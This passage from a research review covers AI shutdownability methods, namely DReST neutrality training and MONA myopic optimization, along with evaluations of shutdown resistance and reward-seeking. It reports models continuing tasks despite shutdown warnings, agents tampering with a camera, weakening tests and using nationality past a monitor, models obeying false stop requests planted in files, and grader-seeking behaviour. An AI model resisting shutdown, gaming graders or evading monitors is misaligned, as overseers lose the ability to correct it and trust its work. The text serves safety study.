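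An agent that chooses randomly between long and short games might also choose randomly whether to resist shutdown. Thornley and colleagues reply that real decisions usually change only the *probability* of each run length. A person who is happy to decide by coin toss has no reason to pay somebody to bias the coin, and they expect capable agents to behave the same way. They describe the full argument as somewhat speculative. The case that these agents won't resist shutdown depends mostly on it, since high neutrality scores in a grid do not show that an agent would be unwilling to give something up for a longer run.

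### Larger agents and language models

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) trained neural networks with DReST on 976 grids and tested them on 200 others with new designs. The DReST agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality with two standard algorithms, while ordinary agents scored zero. The DReST agents were also more useful on the new grids, scoring 0.74 against the ordinary agents' 0.67 and 0.64, but were less useful on the training grids. The researchers suspect that choosing at random kept the DReST agents from memorizing the training grids.

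They then trained Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, on text descriptions of such grids. In 1,000 test prompts, it chose the best long game 436 times and the best short game 564 times, and never chose a worse option. In another 100 prompts, the model could make a longer run more likely by influencing a human overseer. A model with ordinary training did so 91 percent of the time, while the DReST model did so 47 percent of the time.

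That is a large drop, but the prompts had two options, so 47 percent is roughly what choosing at random would produce. DReST had trained the model to choose at random, so this result alone can't show that the model had become unwilling to give something up for a longer run.

The team's later write-up, *Towards shutdownable agents*, describes a better test on two larger models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test's 500 prompts have the same structure as the earlier example, in which an agent could spend a tenth of a coin to make a press of the shutdown button less likely. Influencing shutdown raises the expected score overall but lowers it for any given run length, so a neutral model should never do it.

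| | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% | 30% | 42% | 23% |
| Prompts where influencing was the likeliest choice | 59% | 1% | 53% | 0% |

Both averages ended well below one half, so added randomness cannot explain them, but they are also well above zero. A system that samples its actions from these probabilities, as language models usually do, would still give something up to influence its shutdown in about a quarter of cases.

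Control prompts suggest that the two models learned different things. Qwen behaved as the theory predicts. It still favored influencing shutdown when this improved the score at every run length, and was close to indifferent when doing so did not lower the score. Llama became reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so was better at every run length, so it may have learned something closer to "leave shutdown alone". Such a rule would be just as safe in these prompts, but less useful.

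None of this stops an agent from creating helpers that resist shutdown. A reply under the write-up acknowledges that POST alone does not guarantee against this, but argues that exact copies of a neutral agent would also be neutral, and that the agent would not give up anything to hide what it was doing. Cullen and colleagues build on MIRI's *Corrigibility* paper and do not cite the 2016 agenda.

### Optimizing one step at a time

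POST targets the incentive to keep running. Researchers at Google DeepMind targeted a broader class of incentives, those that arise because an early action can make later rewards easier to get. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, call their method myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning favors an action according to the reward it earns now plus all the rewards expected afterwards. MONA leaves out the later rewards and adds an overseer's judgement:

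score(s, a) = r(s, a) + approval(s, a).

The approval term reflects how useful the overseer *expects* action a to be for the rest of the task. The overseer can be a person, a model of human judgement or another AI, but must not look at what the action led to. The agent can still learn long plans, provided that each step looks sensible to the overseer in advance. In the language of causal influence diagrams, the agent has no incentive to control anything that happens after the current step, but it still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about that step.

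Suppose a programmer AI first writes tests and then writes code that must pass them. Easy and thorough tests both earn a reward of 0.9, because the grader checks only that they are correct. The code then earns 1.0 if the tests were easy and 0.6 if they were thorough. Ordinary training adds the two rewards, so it favors easy tests, which total 1.9, over thorough ones, which total 1.5. MONA counts only the tests' own reward when training the test-writing step, and that is 0.9 either way, so nothing pushes the agent toward easy tests.

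The team built three environments in which a plan of two or more steps could earn an undeserved reward. They gave MONA and ordinary training the same reward at each step, so only the planning horizon differed.

| Environment | Ordinary training | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| *Programming*: write tests, then code | Tests became too easy; high reward, but poor code on separate, thorough tests | Lower reward, better code |
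| *Loans*: summarize an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide | Decisions still depended on nationality, although a monitor almost never objected | Decisions did not depend on nationality |
| *Camera*: push one block into a hole while a camera watches | The agent interfered with the camera and collected the reward twice | The agent pushed in one block and finished |

The first two environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, and the third was a grid world. In the loan data, the applicant's cash flow predicted the right decision 70 percent of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. The agent trained with MONA scored about as well as an agent could without using nationality. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply, but the MONA agent's did not.

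Judged by what the designers wanted, MONA sacrificed no performance in these environments, but they were built to reward cheating. MONA does worse on tasks where an agent could learn from outcomes something that the overseer doesn't know. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Experts thought it was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would not have approved of it in advance, so MONA would probably never have learned it. A search for a cure for Parkinson's disease may need similarly unexpected steps. For this reason, the researchers do not recommend MONA for present systems, and developed it for future ones whose plans people cannot evaluate.

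The quality of the approval also matters. In the loan task, the team tried basing approval on the decisions that a fixed copy of the model made after reading each summary. The dependence on nationality came back because the approval now contained information about outcomes. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduced the grid world and had a program learn the approval. In small pilot runs, the best learned overseer led to no observed cheating. However, the agent showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time, compared with 99.9 percent under perfect approval, so it was safe mainly because it rarely did the task.

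The starting model's behavior also affects the results. *MONA three month later*, a follow-up by the same researchers, reports that in early versions of the programming task the model rarely tried to cheat, and ordinary training then also produced safe behavior. In the grid world, the researchers started MONA training with an agent that already cheated, and the training removed the cheating. The MONA paper cites Taylor's quantilizers and Christiano's 2014 proposal for agents that act on approval, but not MIRI's agenda.

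### Do current models resist shutdown?

In 2025, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, gave 13 leading models a list of mathematics problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would run a script that shut the model down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. According to Thorstad, the three most capable models (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, and xAI's Grok 4) resisted 88 to 95 percent of the time.

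The models had instructions to finish the problems and no instruction to accept shutdown. When the researchers added one, resistance fell to zero for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67 percent when the researchers explained that shutdown should go ahead even if it interrupted the task, and to 2 percent when they said the shutdown instruction took priority over all others.

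Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that the remaining resistance came from unclear instructions. When they told three models that allowing shutdown meant continuing to ask for the next problem, the resistance disappeared. It also disappeared when they explained that the models would be wiped and replaced by a more capable system. An agent trying to survive should have resisted more after hearing that.

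This is good evidence against a drive to survive, but an instrumental incentive does not require such a drive. The original result fits Omohundro's argument well, since shutdown would have left the task unfinished. The clarified versions show that most of these models give a clear request more weight than the task, which is the point of Thorstad's comparison with his dog. He adds that the study used one harmless task and that most of the trouble under clear instructions came from one model.

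*ShutdownMod*, a larger evaluation from October 2026 by Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, including Thornley, dealt with the ambiguity directly. It inserted requests to stop into recordings of programming tasks and asked seven newer models what to do next. The requests ranged from a plain "stop now" to a notice that the task had been cancelled. Each model could stop, postpone, refuse, or check a digital signature to see whether the request came from its operator. Over 63,000 trials, models failed to comply in 0.8 percent of cases on SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percent on Terminal-Bench 2 (both programming benchmarks) and 1.4 percent on SWE-chat, a collection of real developers' sessions.

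The team also ran the benchmark tasks without any way to check a request. In a third test, they hid a false request to stop inside the files and query results that the model had to read, where the right response was to carry on. These are the results on Terminal-Bench 2:

| Model | Did not stop, signature available | Did not stop, no signature | Stopped for a false request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
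| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

Fable 5 ignored nearly a quarter of the unsigned shutdown requests and none of the signed ones, and it almost never complied with a false request. Its refusals seem to reflect caution about who was asking. Gemini 3.1 Pro complied with most requests of every kind, so a stranger could stop it as easily as its operator could. A low rate of resistance therefore does not show that a model responds correctly to shutdown requests.

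Doubt about authority doesn't explain all the failures. On SWE-chat, 61 percent came after the model had checked the signature and learned that it was genuine. In about a quarter of the SWE-chat failures, the model's stated reason was that the task came first. Kimi K3, told that it had nearly used up its budget and must stop, wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Notices that the task had been cancelled produced the fewest failures in all three settings, as one would expect if the models kept going because the task still seemed worth finishing. Some failures were just mistakes. In 18.5 percent of those on SWE-chat, the model agreed to stop but chose the command for postponing.

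The rates are low and come from single responses to a recorded history in which the benchmark models could not carry out any commands. They still fall short of MIRI's standard. At a 1.4 percent failure rate, an operator who made 100 independent stop requests would have about a 76 percent chance of seeing at least one fail.

### When training favors the grader

All these tests measure a model at one point in its development. Developers often continue training afterward with rewards for finishing tasks, which might undo a hedge. One reason to suspect this is *reward-seeking*, in which a model learns to aim for whatever it believes the grader rewards, whether or not its users want it.

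Reward-seeking is hard to detect because graders usually reward what users want. A model that starts writing code in the style its grader rewards may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like the style too. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), from Apollo Research and OpenAI, separated the two explanations in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained a model further on invented documents so that it came to believe its grader rewarded one thing and its users or developers wanted another, then observed which it did.

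They applied this to versions of o3 saved at different stages of a single reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. Later versions more often favored what the grader rewards over what the user wants. Højmark and colleagues compare the general problem to CoinRun, where "go right" and "get the coin" earned the same reward. Similarly, doing what the grader rewards and doing what the user wants earn the same reward on most training tasks. The finding covers one model family, and a released model would also receive safety training.

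*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, provides evidence for the same conclusion. Its experiments placed language models in four games with unannounced loopholes, and the models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to.

The variety of training tasks may explain this. Suppose developers spread 1,000 rounds of training evenly over 100 tasks. A habit that helps with only one task gets reinforced about 10 times, whereas "work out what the grader wants, then do it" can be reinforced in all 1,000 rounds. The general strategy can therefore start out much rarer and still become dominant. *Physics of RL* derives this result in a toy mathematical model, where enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant by the end, however rare it is at the start. The o3 experiment did not vary the range of tasks,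 so it did not test this prediction.

A model's goals beyond reward are even less clear. Some people who read o3's reasoning from late in its training concluded that it was seeking only reward in each episode, and found that reassuring. A comment on *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* disagrees and argues that "we can't tell what it is". A model with some other goal might also seek reward during training if a high score helped it keep that goal.

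DReST training would give perfect scores both to a model that has no preference about run length and to a model that does whatever the grader rewards, because both would choose lengths at random. The two could behave quite differently once the second model believed that nobody was grading it, or that the grader now valued finished tasks. Thornley and colleagues hope that neutrality will be easier to instill than good values, because run length is easy to observe and the rule is simple. Easy observation helps designers reward the right behavior, but it doesn't determine the motive that the model learns. The language models in the DReST experiments were also tested directly after DReST training, so the results provide little evidence about how long the effect would last under other rewards.

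MONA has a related gap. It removes the *training* incentive for plans of several steps, and Farquhar and colleagues note that a model may still pursue such plans if it acquired the tendency elsewhere. A model that came to care about reward in general during earlier training could plan for future rewards even though MONA never paid it for doing so. Using MONA for all of the reinforcement learning would reduce this risk, at the price of every strategy that an overseer could not have endorsed in advance. (KL penalties, which hold a model near its starting point, would help only if the starting point was free of the tendency.)

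### Tests that look like tests

A model that recognizes a test may behave better, or it may treat the scenario as a harmless exercise and behave worse, so the error could go in either direction. Biyani and colleagues measured how recognizable their shutdown tests were by having two other language models estimate the probability that each transcript came from an evaluation. The benchmark transcripts averaged about 0.95 and 0.98. The real developers' sessions averaged 0.43 before the request to stop and 0.79 after it.

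The tests on real sessions scored 0.79, and the same judges gave genuine transcripts from ordinary use an average of 0.81, so by this measure the tests were about as natural as real use. Models did not consistently behave worse on these tests than on SWE-bench. Qwen and Kimi more often failed to stop, while DeepSeek did so less often. The comparison can't show how much any model adjusted its behavior, because the judges were not the models under test and the settings also had different interfaces.

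Højmark and colleagues' method avoids part of the problem. The conflict between grader and user is in the model's beliefs, so the prompt does not have to mention it and can look like any other request. They suggest using the same approach for other tendencies that models might hide when they suspect a test. For instance, one could train a model to believe that its operators shut down systems that finish early, then see whether it works more slowly.

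Such an experiment would also address a gap in the existing shutdown tests. ShutdownMod measures whether a model stops when asked, so an agent that manipulated its operators into never asking would get a perfect score. Those tests also gave the model its goal in the prompt. A model that acquired its own goal in training might have much stronger reasons to resist shutdown than an unfinished programming task provides.
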